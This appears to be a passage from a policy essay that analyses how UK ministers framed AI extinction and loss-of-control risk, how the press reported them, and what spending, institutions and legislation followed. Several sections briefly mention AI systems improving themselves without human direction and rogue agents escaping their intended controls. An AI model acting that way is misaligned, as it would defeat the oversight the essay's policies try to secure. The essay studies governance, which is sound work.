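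Ministers also use statements to signal to people they cannot command. Burnham had no legal power to make AI companies open their models to outside experts, so he asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. He also had other governments in mind when he told MPs, in the transcript that Byrne published, that AI lacked "the guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". Donald Trump was an odd authority to cite, because he had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. But a G20 agreement would need American support, and Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, mentions reports that the White House had warned G20 members against new global rules. Burnham probably borrowed Trump's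 word to make the idea easier for Trump to accept.

Some statements prepare the public for later action. Burnham called his evidence the start of "a new conversation about AI", and voters who have heard a warning may be more willing to accept the disadvantages of acting on it.

Finally, ministers can make a statement instead of acting. This is hard to spot on the day, because an honest promise and an empty one look the same. One sign is that ministers announce the same thing twice. Narayan announced a National Cyber Action Plan on 12 October, according to Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office listed the plan again in its release of 30 November, this time with a publication date of 9 December. Another sign is a promise to consider something. In the same release, ministers promised to amend a cyber security bill to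 commit themselves to reviewing whether its rules should cover government services. The attack on DWP had just shown why that mattered. A review may be sensible if nobody knows what the rules would cost each department, but it does not itself protect government computers.

### How much each form binds the speaker

The form of a statement affects how easily a minister can disown it later. The five common forms run from the loosest to the tightest:

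| Form | Who chooses the words | What makes them hard to disown | Strongest language in the UK cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast interview | The minister, live, in reply to a journalist | A recording | "Incredibly worried", reportedly about extinction |
| Speech | The minister and advisers, in advance | A published text | Humanity could lose control of AI completely, in unlikely cases |
| Joint statement | Everyone who puts their name to it | The other parties | "Existential threats", as a topic of discussion |
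| Evidence to a committee | The minister, though MPs choose the questions | An official transcript and a duty to correct errors | AI could cause "significant harm" |
| Written statement to Parliament | The minister and officials, in advance | The same duty, and no chance to plead a slip of the tongue | A significant risk to public safety and national security, if capabilities outran control |

The top and bottom of the table differ in whether the minister was speaking to Parliament. The Ministerial Code, the rulebook for ministers, sets rules for statements to Parliament that don't apply to a breakfast radio interview. Ministers must give Parliament accurate information and correct any mistake quickly, and a minister who knowingly misleads MPs should offer to resign.

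MPs can also return to a subject. The Liaison Committee usually questions the prime minister three times a year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)*, so Burnham can expect its members to ask within months what has happened to his proposed compact. Prime ministers sometimes write to the committee after a session. The letter about the session of 23 March 2026, when Starmer was prime minister, is dated three weeks later. Burnham's letter on AI was sent on the evening of his session.

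In these five examples, the more binding the type of statement, the milder its language. Five examples are too few to establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect one. Interviewers want striking answers, and officials cannot edit them, whereas several officials may review a written statement and remove whatever they could not defend. A government's most alarming quotation is therefore likely to come from its least binding type of statement.

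The ranking covers only what ministers say, and is a poor guide to whether action will follow. Narayan's written statement of 7 September 2026 took the most binding form, but most of the measures in it had already begun. A firm promise made on the radio is less binding in form, but it can still be very awkward for a minister to break.

### "Existential threats", 24 May 2023

After Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the Guardian reported that No 10 had acknowledged existential risk from AI for the first time. The report was based on one sentence in the joint statement that the UK government published that day. According to that sentence, the prime minister and the executives "discussed the risks of the technology". The examples were disinformation, threats to national security and, last, "existential threats".

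The drafters wrote that those at the meeting "discussed" the possibility that AI might end humanity. Elsewhere in the statement, they used stronger verbs for Sunak's own views, writing that he "made clear" that AI could positively transform humanity and "set out" how regulation would have to keep pace. They did not quote him on that possibility, say who had raised it, or indicate how likely anyone in the room thought it was.

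"Acknowledged" is still a fair word for what the sentence does. The drafters counted existential threats among "the risks of the technology" and did not call them alleged or theoretical. All four parties let the phrase stand, and a prime minister's office usually chooses a word like "existential" deliberately when it writes a news release.

The Guardian's phrase "for the first time" is less well supported. Eight weeks earlier, the government's white paper had mentioned existential risks from AGI, and Boris Johnson's ministers had written about the long-term risk in 2021. The claim is defensible because it was about No 10, but many readers would have taken it to mean the whole government.

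If TIME's sources were right, Sunak raised the risks himself at the meeting and questioned the executives about them. The headline went further than the text, but it may have been closer to what happened. A careful reader in May 2023 could conclude little more than that Sunak was willing to be associated with the subject, and would probably have underestimated his interest in it.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023

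On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, Sunak himself described the risks of AI in a speech at the Royal Society in London. He started with misuse, such as building chemical or biological weapons, spreading terror, and committing fraud. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. On extinction, he quoted the experts' statement of 30 May.

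He added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that a government should prepare even if the chance was small, because the consequences would be so serious.

The nickname "Dr Doom", which appeared in the coverage, reflects the warning but not the caveats or the parts of the speech about what AI could do for medicine and the economy. But journalists had some excuse. Prime ministers rarely talk about the end of humanity, so the warning was more newsworthy than the prime minister's view that it was unlikely.

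The caveats also protected Sunak whatever happened, because he had both warned of the risk and called it unlikely. Hedging this way carries little risk for the speaker, so it is weak evidence of careful thought. His plan for AISI, which he announced in the same speech, is better evidence that he meant what he said.

### Burnham's evidence of 30 November 2026

The spoken and written versions of Burnham's statement differ on the phrase that led most of the coverage. In the quotation his office had prepared, the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". According to ABC News, he told MPs in the committee room that we were already "at the tipping point".

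He also seems to have meant different things by "tipping point". In the Prime Minister's Office release, it is the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. In his spoken remarks, it is the moment when AI could become "a technology that creates significant harm". AI could become that harmful without being able to improve itself in this way, because criminals could do great harm with models designed entirely by people.

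Reporters used different versions of the remark. The Associated Press wrote in its headline that the world was "at" a tipping point, which matches what Burnham said aloud. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, an article for Politics.co.uk published 35 minutes after the No 10 release, wrote that AI was "nearing" one, which matches the release. He also quoted Burnham as telling the committee about AI improving itself "without human direction" in ways nobody could guarantee to control. In the release, that phrase appears without quotation marks, in No 10's summary of Burnham's remarks.

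The press preserved the main hedge fairly well. AISI's directors had written that they "remain highly uncertain" whether AI might outpace people's ability to control it. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters report, and Self both quoted those words. ABC News used a noticeably weaker hedge, writing that AISI "believes, though is not certain". Someone who is 95 per cent sure of something is not certain of it, but is not highly uncertain either.

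Reporters were less careful about the attack on DWP. The Prime Minister's Office had written only that the signs "suggested" the use of AI tools. ABC News wrote that Burnham "disclosed" that AI tools had enabled the attack, and Self wrote that he "confirmed" it, although Self gave the more cautious wording further down. Reporters use both verbs for established facts. Burnham may be partly responsible, because both reports quote the phrase "enabled using AI tools", which differs slightly from the wording of the release, so he probably said it himself.

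Press reports gave little space to Burnham's reassurances. He told MPs that he did not want "to alarm anybody", that AI had to remain a force for good, and that it would bring huge gains in health research and productivity over the next decade. The Straits Times reported his remark about doom in the ninth of eleven paragraphs. The Associated Press left these remarks out but included Trump's view of guardrails.

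No 10 did not use the words "existential" or "extinction" in its release. Readers could reasonably take the prime minister's insistence that humans "must always retain control" as a reference to something very serious, but that would be an inference.

The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (2026), a Chinese-language round-up of foreign reports published by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 on 3 December, reported that Burnham had warned that AI's development had already gone beyond human control. Within three days, the claim had lost AISI's qualifiers "could", "believe" and "highly uncertain".

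### Narayan on the radio, 2 December 2026

Two days after Burnham's evidence, Narayan gave interviews to Times Radio and to *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. The Press Association's political correspondent reported them early that morning. Lynch (2026) opened *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* by writing that Narayan "has suggested he is worried" about the possibility. The headline on the Welsh site Nation.Cymru used "says" instead of "suggested".

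The change of verb matters because agency reporters choose these words carefully. They use "says" when a minister said it, and often use "suggested" when they have combined a question and its answer, for example because the interviewer used the word "extinction" and the minister went along with it.

The phrase "incredibly worried" spread furthest. Powell (2026), in *Ai Apocalypse*, attributed it to the Times Radio interview. Her article rewrites a newspaper column by Emma Brockes about a week of alarming news, so the phrase had passed through two writers. Powell put only those two words in quotation marks, and the rest of the sentence, about "the possibility of AI-led human extinction", is her own wording.

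The two-word quotation doesn't show what Narayan was worried about. If the interviewer asked whether he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and he replied that he was incredibly worried about it, the headline was fair. But if the question mentioned extinction among other things, and he said he was incredibly worried about a whole range of risks, the headline attached his worry to the most dramatic one. Lynch's "suggested" is compatible with both. The word "incredibly" is little help in deciding between them, since British politicians often use it for routine emphasis.

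Narayan's other remark that morning is better documented. Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes it in full: "I personally do have two bank accounts, and to add a bit of resilience". He added that people "might consider" doing the same. The word "do" makes this sound like a reply to a question about his own habits. The question may have come from Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority. *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026), on the trade site ITPro, reports that Rathi had asked much the same thing in an interview with The Times. Narayan also said that British banks were "some of the best protected institutions globally".

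The minister's "might consider" became an instruction in Woollacott's headline and "should" in Slashdot's and in IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Britons warned not to rely on one bank* (2026) made it a warning. These versions were all fairly close to what he meant, and the advice is harmless. But comparing them with his full sentence, which is on record, shows how much certainty a headline can add to a minister's remark in a day. Press reports may have added as much certainty to his remark about extinction, of which only two words survive in quotation marks.

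### Did Narayan change his mind?

Narayan had been talking about these risks all autumn, and the headlines make his views look erratic:

| Date | Occasion | What he said | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Labour's annual conference | Take the warnings seriously, but the steps to an "existential question" are "quite significant and severe" | Countries must "harden and build defenses" |
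| 1 October | Remarks reported by PoliticsHome | The government needs a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" | Too much "doomerism" in Westminster |
| 12 October | Speech at Imperial College London | The government should take predictions by companies and their staff extremely seriously | A "stark warning" on cyber risks |
| 2 December | Radio interviews | "Incredibly worried"; banks are well protected | Worried about human extinction, or open a second account |

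The September remarks are the most revealing, because Fortune asked Narayan directly about Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone. He told Ahmed that he was "much more focused on risks today", chiefly cyberattacks, but also biological and chemical threats and models that went beyond what people had asked them to do. He said one had to jump through "logical loops" to turn any of this into an existential question. Fortune reported this near the end of its article, under a headline about defences. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) retold the story for The Next Web with the same emphasis. Anyone who read only the headlines would not have known that the AI minister was fairly sceptical about extinction risk.

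Three days later, the headline of PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) made him sound more dismissive than the sentence below it, in which he also distanced himself from "boomerism", the opposite error. He was fairly consistent in saying that the risks were real and growing, that the worst case was a long way off, and that people should neither panic nor cheer. But the two headlines together suggest that he went from calling for defences to mocking people's fears within a week.

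By 2 December he sounded different. His views may have changed, he may have emphasized a different point, or journalists may have asked him different questions.

Fortune had already asked him about extinction in September, so the questions were not entirely new. But asking whether extinction is likely is different from asking whether someone is worried about it, and a person can honestly answer no to the first and yes to the second. Suppose that extinction would require five things to go wrong in turn, and that each has a 40 per cent chance once the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 per cent. A minister who believed this could say that the steps were "significant and severe" and also be incredibly worried, without contradicting himself, because a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is terrible.

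He may still have changed his mind. Between October and December he would have learned of the attack on DWP and of AISI's advice to Burnham, but neither is strong evidence about extinction risk. A private briefing could have changed his view further, but there is no sign of one in the public record.

Narayan's emphasis almost certainly changed, and the simplest reason is that the prime minister's had changed too. Under the convention of collective responsibility, ministers must support the government's position in public or resign. In September, Narayan could remark on how many steps lay between a cyberattack and the end of humanity. Two days after Burnham had told the world to draw a line in the sand, the same remark would have led to headlines about a Cabinet split. His audience was also different. Listeners to a national radio station want to know whether to be afraid, while Fortune's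 readers are more likely to run companies that need better security.

Narayan's emphasis therefore probably changed under pressure from a new government position, and his belief may have shifted a little. An interviewer could find out whether it did by quoting his September answer to him and asking whether he still thinks the steps are as severe.

### What the outlets led with

Editors had at least five possible stories that week: extinction, loss of control, the cyberattack on DWP, the G20, and advice about bank accounts. The table sorts thirteen reports of Burnham's and Narayan's remarks by the subject that came first in the headline, or in the opening if the headline was general. It also includes *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (PoliticsHome, 2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), and *What can Andy Burnham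 actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, The Week, 2026).

| Lead | Mainly about Burnham | Mainly about Narayan |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, or a tipping point | The Straits Times, ABC News, Self, PoliticsHome, Woollacott, Barker | None |
| Extinction | None | Lynch, 蕃新聞, Powell |
| Bank accounts | None | Woollacott, IBTimes UK, Eastern Eye, Slashdot |
| The attack on DWP | None | None |
| The G20 | None | None |

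Thirteen reports are a small and haphazard sample, but they show a clear difference between the coverage of Burnham and Narayan. Reports on Burnham agreed about what the story was, as one would expect when No 10 supplies a prepared quotation and a list of principles. Narayan had no such release, and reports on him focused on either the end of humanity or personal finance.

The split seems to depend on what each journalist covers. Lynch writes about politics, and for a political reporter the news was that a minister had gone further than his prime minister. IBTimes UK filed its story under personal finance, and the Guardian article that Slashdot linked to was in that paper's money section. Those writers could also give readers practical advice about bank accounts, whereas there is no comparable advice for surviving extinction. The Guardian, for example, could pass on a bank's advice to check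 that two accounts did not share a banking licence, since accounts that do often run on the same computer systems.

Of these subjects, only the attack on DWP had already disrupted British voters' lives, but it had been news for several days by then, and none of the thirteen led with it. Reuters and the Associated Press mentioned the G20 earlier, in the first sentence and second paragraph respectively, perhaps because both agencies write for readers in many countries.

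These choices can mislead anyone who measures government attention by counting headlines. Reports of the Cabinet committee, the review of cyber defences and the proposal for an international agreement all appeared on 30 November and led with control. A count of the word "extinction" would instead suggest that the government's concern peaked on 2 December, when a minister answered questions on the radio.

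### Five questions to ask about a statement

These questions help in judging how much a minister's statement tells us:

1. Whose words are they? They might be the minister's own, a press officer's, an expert's whom the minister is quoting, or an interviewer's that the minister did not reject.
2. What form did the statement take? A radio answer is easier to disown than a written statement to Parliament.
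3. What was the hedge? Look for "could", "unlikely" and "highly uncertain", and check whether the report kept them.
4. What commitment came with it, if any? A promise to hold a review hardly counts.
5. What has changed since last time? Compare the words with the same minister's previous answer to the same question, if there is one.

Ahmed reported that Burnham, in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, called frontier AI companies a "multiplier of risk" and said that Britain could be an honest broker between competing national interests.

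"Multiplier of risk" is in quotation marks, so the words are Burnham's, while "honest broker" is Ahmed's paraphrase. Burnham is unlikely to have used his phrase carelessly, because speeches to other heads of government are prepared. But the quotation is too short to show whether he hedged it, and it would be unwise to judge how strongly he meant it without the surrounding sentences. His offer to act as a broker only states a position, since he could withdraw it without losing anything. In November 2024, Starmer's cabinet had listened to the head of one of these companies as someone who might solve the government's problems. Burnham described the same companies as a source of danger about ten weeks before he told the Liaison Committee that he was starting a new conversation.

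## What a shift in attention changes in policy

By early December 2026 Burnham's government had found several hundred million pounds for defences against AI, set up a Cabinet committee, amended a cyber security bill and started work on an agreement for the G20. Like Sunak's government at the end of 2023, it had no law on frontier AI. Both prime ministers changed spending and public bodies within months, but barely changed the legal position of the companies building frontier models.

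### Money

When Sunak turned to existential risk in May 2023, he redirected the £100 million his taskforce had received in April. Not having to ask the Treasury for more money probably helped him move fast.

Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, found new money, though ministers announced most of it three times. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four security items on 24 October. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), in City AM, reported that Healey's Budget on 28 October included those four and two more. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office described the money again and put the total at £500 million.

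| Item | Amount | Purpose | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures | 24 October |
| AISI | £120m extra | Testing models, research and technical standards | 24 October |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | 24 October |
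| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences | 24 October |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that escape their intended controls | 28 October |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils | 28 October |

These items total £479 million, which No 10 probably rounded up to £500 million, although its description left out biosecurity. No 10 counted £200 million from the last Spending Review separately. City AM's headline figure of £700 million was higher because it also covered support for British technology companies, such as £60 million for the government's Sovereign AI Fund.

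Only the £40 million unit, 8 per cent of the total, is mainly about loss of control. AISI works on both loss of control and misuse, and counting all of its £120 million would raise the loss-of-control share to 33 per cent. Ordinary cyber defence gets £154 million, or 32 per cent, and the rest is for biosecurity, where ministers mostly fear natural outbreaks and people misusing AI. Burnham's warning a month later was mainly about systems that could build themselves without human control, so it did not reflect where most of the money had gone.

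AISI's extra £120 million is more than the original taskforce's entire budget, but the two sums are hard to compare without knowing how long each has to last. The extra money would come to £60 million a year over two years, or £30 million a year over four. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are not public spending, and they will cost the companies less than £200 million if the companies value them at their normal prices.

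### Public bodies

Sunak launched AISI a little over six months after the taskforce's first funding. By October 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

Burnham has created more bodies than Sunak did, but some would be easy to abolish. His Cabinet committee consists of ministers who have other jobs, so a successor could stop calling meetings without making anyone redundant. An AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. Both bodies are also supposed to help Britain benefit from AI, so a prime minister who lost interest in existential risk could shift their focus to growth without changing their names, much as Sunak shifted his taskforce from growth to safety.

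The new agentic security unit and the biosecurity laboratory should be harder to undo once they have staff and equipment. The unit grew out of a set of defence measures that Narayan announced on 12 October:

- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find flaws in its own software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments.
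- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- Ministers would consider adding AI cyber risks and loss of control to a cyber security bill already before Parliament.
- The government would look at how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what AI companies say about their systems.

The software programme is ordinary cyber defence. The planning for agent incidents concerns loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that existing emergency plans might not be enough because an incident involving agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. This was only a plan on 12 October, but sixteen days later the Budget gave the new unit £40 million to monitor rogue agents and respond to incidents. Verification deals with both kinds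 of risk, and ministers promised more details in the coming months.

### How AISI fed back into policy

Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy changes the politics that shape later policies. AISI is a fairly clear example. Sunak set it up, its measurements and advice helped bring the subject back in 2026, and ministers then gave it more money and new work on international standards.

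A testing body reduces what Jones and Baumgartner call information costs. In the threshold example, the evidence grew by 2 units a month and the government acted once the gap reached 10, in the fifth month. Suppose AI companies publish only half of what they know. A government that relied on them would see the gap grow by 1 unit a month and act only in the tenth month. With its own testers, it could see the whole gap and act five months earlier. Narayan made a similar argument to Parliament when he wrote that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks.

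AISI could do little about the other problems. Its worrying results on cyber tasks were available in May 2026, but Starmer's ministers did not change course.

The letter also does not prove that Burnham needed AISI to change his mind. OpenAI and outside researchers had published accounts of the July incident, and Dutch politicians took up the subject without any advice from AISI. He might have given much the same warning with a letter from a university, though he would have had more trouble showing that the warning came from people with access to the models and no commercial interest in them.

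AISI's survival also doesn't mean its warning is correct, since a body that looks for dangers has some interest in reporting them. But Healey had announced the £120 million five weeks before the directors' letter, so they did not write it to win that money.

The example of AISI does not show that governments should generally set up institutions at moments of alarm. If Starmer had closed it in 2025, there would have been no letter, and few people would now be discussing what it might have found. Peters and Hogwood's figures on American agencies are better evidence that organisations outlast public concern, but the figures count reorganisations and do not measure whether the surviving agencies were useful.

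### The AI bill

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models, and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would seek to legislate. Ministers then delayed the bill twice in 2025. Twenty-nine months after the speech, the government has not introduced it.

Pressure for a law grew sharply in September 2026. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a backbench bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government said it did not support the bill, so it had very little chance of passing, because backbench bills seldom become law without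 the government's help.

The signatories also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he announced a plan to do so later that month. This doesn't show that they persuaded him, since the presidency was an obvious opportunity and he was already preparing for it.

Ministers have since become firmer that Britain should not legislate alone. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for comprehensive AI legislation, but in its reply on 20 November the government emphasised the role of existing regulators. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed a further law, and he gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a BBC interview on 6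 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI.

The government's reliance on existing regulators resembles the approach in the March 2023 white paper, which Sunak's ministers published before he took up existential risk. Two periods of intense attention have produced new institutions, many speeches and some funding. But Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026.

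### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

At the Labour conference in September 2026, Narayan argued that Britain did not need a bill because it had in effect banned superintelligence already. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes his argument. He said Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to create a frontier model that uses the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

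The lack of data centres is a practical obstacle rather than a ban. It may be temporary, because the government's own AI Opportunities Action Plan calls for far more computing power.

The copyright argument sounds more like a legal one. Developers usually train large language models on huge amounts of text that other people own, and copying it without permission can infringe copyright. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses material without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to license enough text.

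A company that risks a lawsuit, unlike one that faces a ban, can settle, buy a licence, or decide that the damages are worth paying. Copyright owners can also choose not to sue, whereas a government that had banned superintelligence would want to stop it whether or not a newspaper publisher had complained.

Whether training a model infringes copyright is also unrelated to how dangerous the model is. A student who trained a small translation program on pirated novels might infringe copyright without endangering anyone, while a company with licences for all its training text could train an extremely dangerous model. Sobel's bill would cover deployment and operation as well as development, but Narayan's argument gives no grounds for stopping someone in Britain from running a superintelligence that an American company trained in the United States.

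British courts have not ruled on training either. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing said the dispute between Getty Images and Stability AI was the closest they had come. Getty argued that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by training an image model on its pictures. By the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it abandoned that claim.

Narayan was probably right that no company is about to train a frontier model in Britain, and copyright may be one reason. But if ministers relaxed copyright law to attract AI companies, they would also lift the supposed ban, perhaps without Parliament discussing superintelligence.

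### The cyber security bill

The AI bill has made no progress, but the government has added AI to another bill very quickly. Starmer's ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to a summary by the science department (DSIT), *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), so it was well under way before Burnham took office. The bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires the organisations covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

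On 12 October 2026 Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. The contrast with the AI bill fits the friction theory well. A new bill needs a slot in the parliamentary timetable and agreement across government on its whole purpose. The existing bill already had both, so ministers only had to agree on a clause.

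Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the clause as a way for the government to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In a critical article for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. She says a model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill if an energy company relied on the model. She also objects that the government added such a broad power at the last main stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

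Both descriptions could be accurate, because much depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. The government plans to write these rules after consulting industry, and they could create a reporting scheme or something closer to a regulator of foreign developers.

The Cabinet Office named loss of control as one of the risks it wanted the bill to address, but the bill's purpose is to keep essential services running. A rogue agent that shut down a hospital's computers would clearly fall within that purpose, but one that escaped from a test in California and did no damage in Britain probably would not. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

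The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was then close to becoming law, but six days later No 10 was still promising the amendment that would commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services.

A separate promise in the Budget, to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, could eventually matter more for ordinary cyber security. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, and notes that it takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document. Consulting does not oblige ministers to change the law, and insecure software would be a problem even without AI.

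### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Sunak's main diplomatic result was a series of summits, held at Bletchley in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. The summits continued, as AISI did, but they moved further from their original subject. AISI had permanent staff who had joined to study dangerous capabilities, while each summit had a new host who could choose the theme. The Delhi meeting was called the AI Impact Summit.

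Burnham's plan uses an organisation that already exists. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that he wanted Britain to broker a global agreement. At the party conference later that month, he described it as a code to capture AI's benefits while being "clear-eyed about its risks". On 30 November he called it the Manchester Compact and set out four guardrails. British law currently requires little of what they call for:

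| Guardrail | Main concern | Present position in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Loss of control | No legal duty on frontier developers |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Loss of control and misuse | No general duty; the cyber bill covers serious attacks on essential services |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Loss of control and misuse | AISI tests models with the companies' consent |
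| AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | Misuse | General criminal law, such as the law on fraud |

All four guardrails are broad enough for most governments to accept, but they are hard to put into practice. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's directors told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend. If they are right, nobody can yet fully comply with the first guardrail. Governments could still agree on a weaker rule that is easier to check, such as requiring developers to be able to shut a system down and to show how they would do it.

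AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those will be a better guide to the compact than the guardrails are. Burnham wants G20 members to agree the compact at the summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, which is also Barker's target. He accepts that governments may have to start earlier. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold in the twelve months before the summit.

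The G20 has advantages over a new series of summits because it includes the United States and China, whose support Krasodomski considers essential, and its leaders would be meeting anyway. But it works by consensus, so any large member can block an agreement or insist on vague wording, and its declarations are not legally binding. Even a successful compact might therefore be a shared position like the Bletchley Declaration, unless governments then wrote its standards into their own laws or contracts. Some of the preparation is happening outside the G20. On 4 December, King Charles hosted a summit at Dumfries House in Scotland that agreed a set of AI principles.

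### How far Britain can act alone

Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Britain could ban the use of such a model, but its developer could not recall the copies.

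In the BBC interview, Reynolds gave the government's main argument against acting alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, quotes him as worrying about what would happen if Britain took legal action and "lost access to the frontier models". He thought legally requiring independent testing before release would be counterproductive. He said that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having companies but no rules. Independent checks are part of the third guardrail, so Burnham's government wants other countries to agree to a principle that it is not yet willing to enforce at home.

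Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He has a point, since governments already regulate imported cars and medicines, and manufacturers comply because they want the customers. The argument is weaker for AI if a company would rather lose British sales than show outsiders its newest model or delay its release everywhere.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives a rough idea of how regulation affects access to models. Companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union, which has a broad AI law. Even if regulation caused the whole difference, it would affect only 4 releases in every 100, which is far from losing access to frontier models. The effect in the UK could be larger, however, because the EU's much bigger market gives companies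 more reason to accept its rules, and a compulsory test before release could be more demanding than any rule that contributed to the EU delays.

A law could also endanger AISI's work. The Guardian reported that officials feared AISI would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. That access is valuable, as AISI showed recently when it found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. The government also seems to need to defend this access regularly. In October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" it.

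AISI's success has therefore created an argument against the bill that Labour promised. The more useful its voluntary access to companies' models becomes, the more ministers have to lose by antagonising the companies. Holding back the bill is reasonable as long as the companies keep cooperating. But a company could refuse to let AISI test a particularly worrying model, just when ministers would most want it tested, and without a law they could not require the test.

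Britain can do much more on its own about ordinary cyber defence. It can fix its own software, protect its hospitals and require its power companies to report attacks, whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. This may explain why so much of the Budget money went to defences at home, though Burnham's warning was about loss of control. Better defences would also help against a rogue AI agent that tried to get into British computers, but they would not stop a company abroad from building a system it could not control.

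## Does attention to existential risk crowd out present harms?

None of the six AI security items in the October 2026 Budget was for discrimination, surveillance or employers' use of AI to manage staff. Campaigners on those subjects have complained since 2023 that existential risk takes up attention that ministers owe to people whom AI is already hurting. Their argument has four premises:

1. Government attention is limited.
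2. Existential risk and present harms compete for the same share of it.
3. When UK ministers turned to existential risk, present harms lost attention.
4. The loss was not worth the gain.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited. The other premises are much less certain, and some critics' arguments do not depend on all of them.

### Who has made the argument

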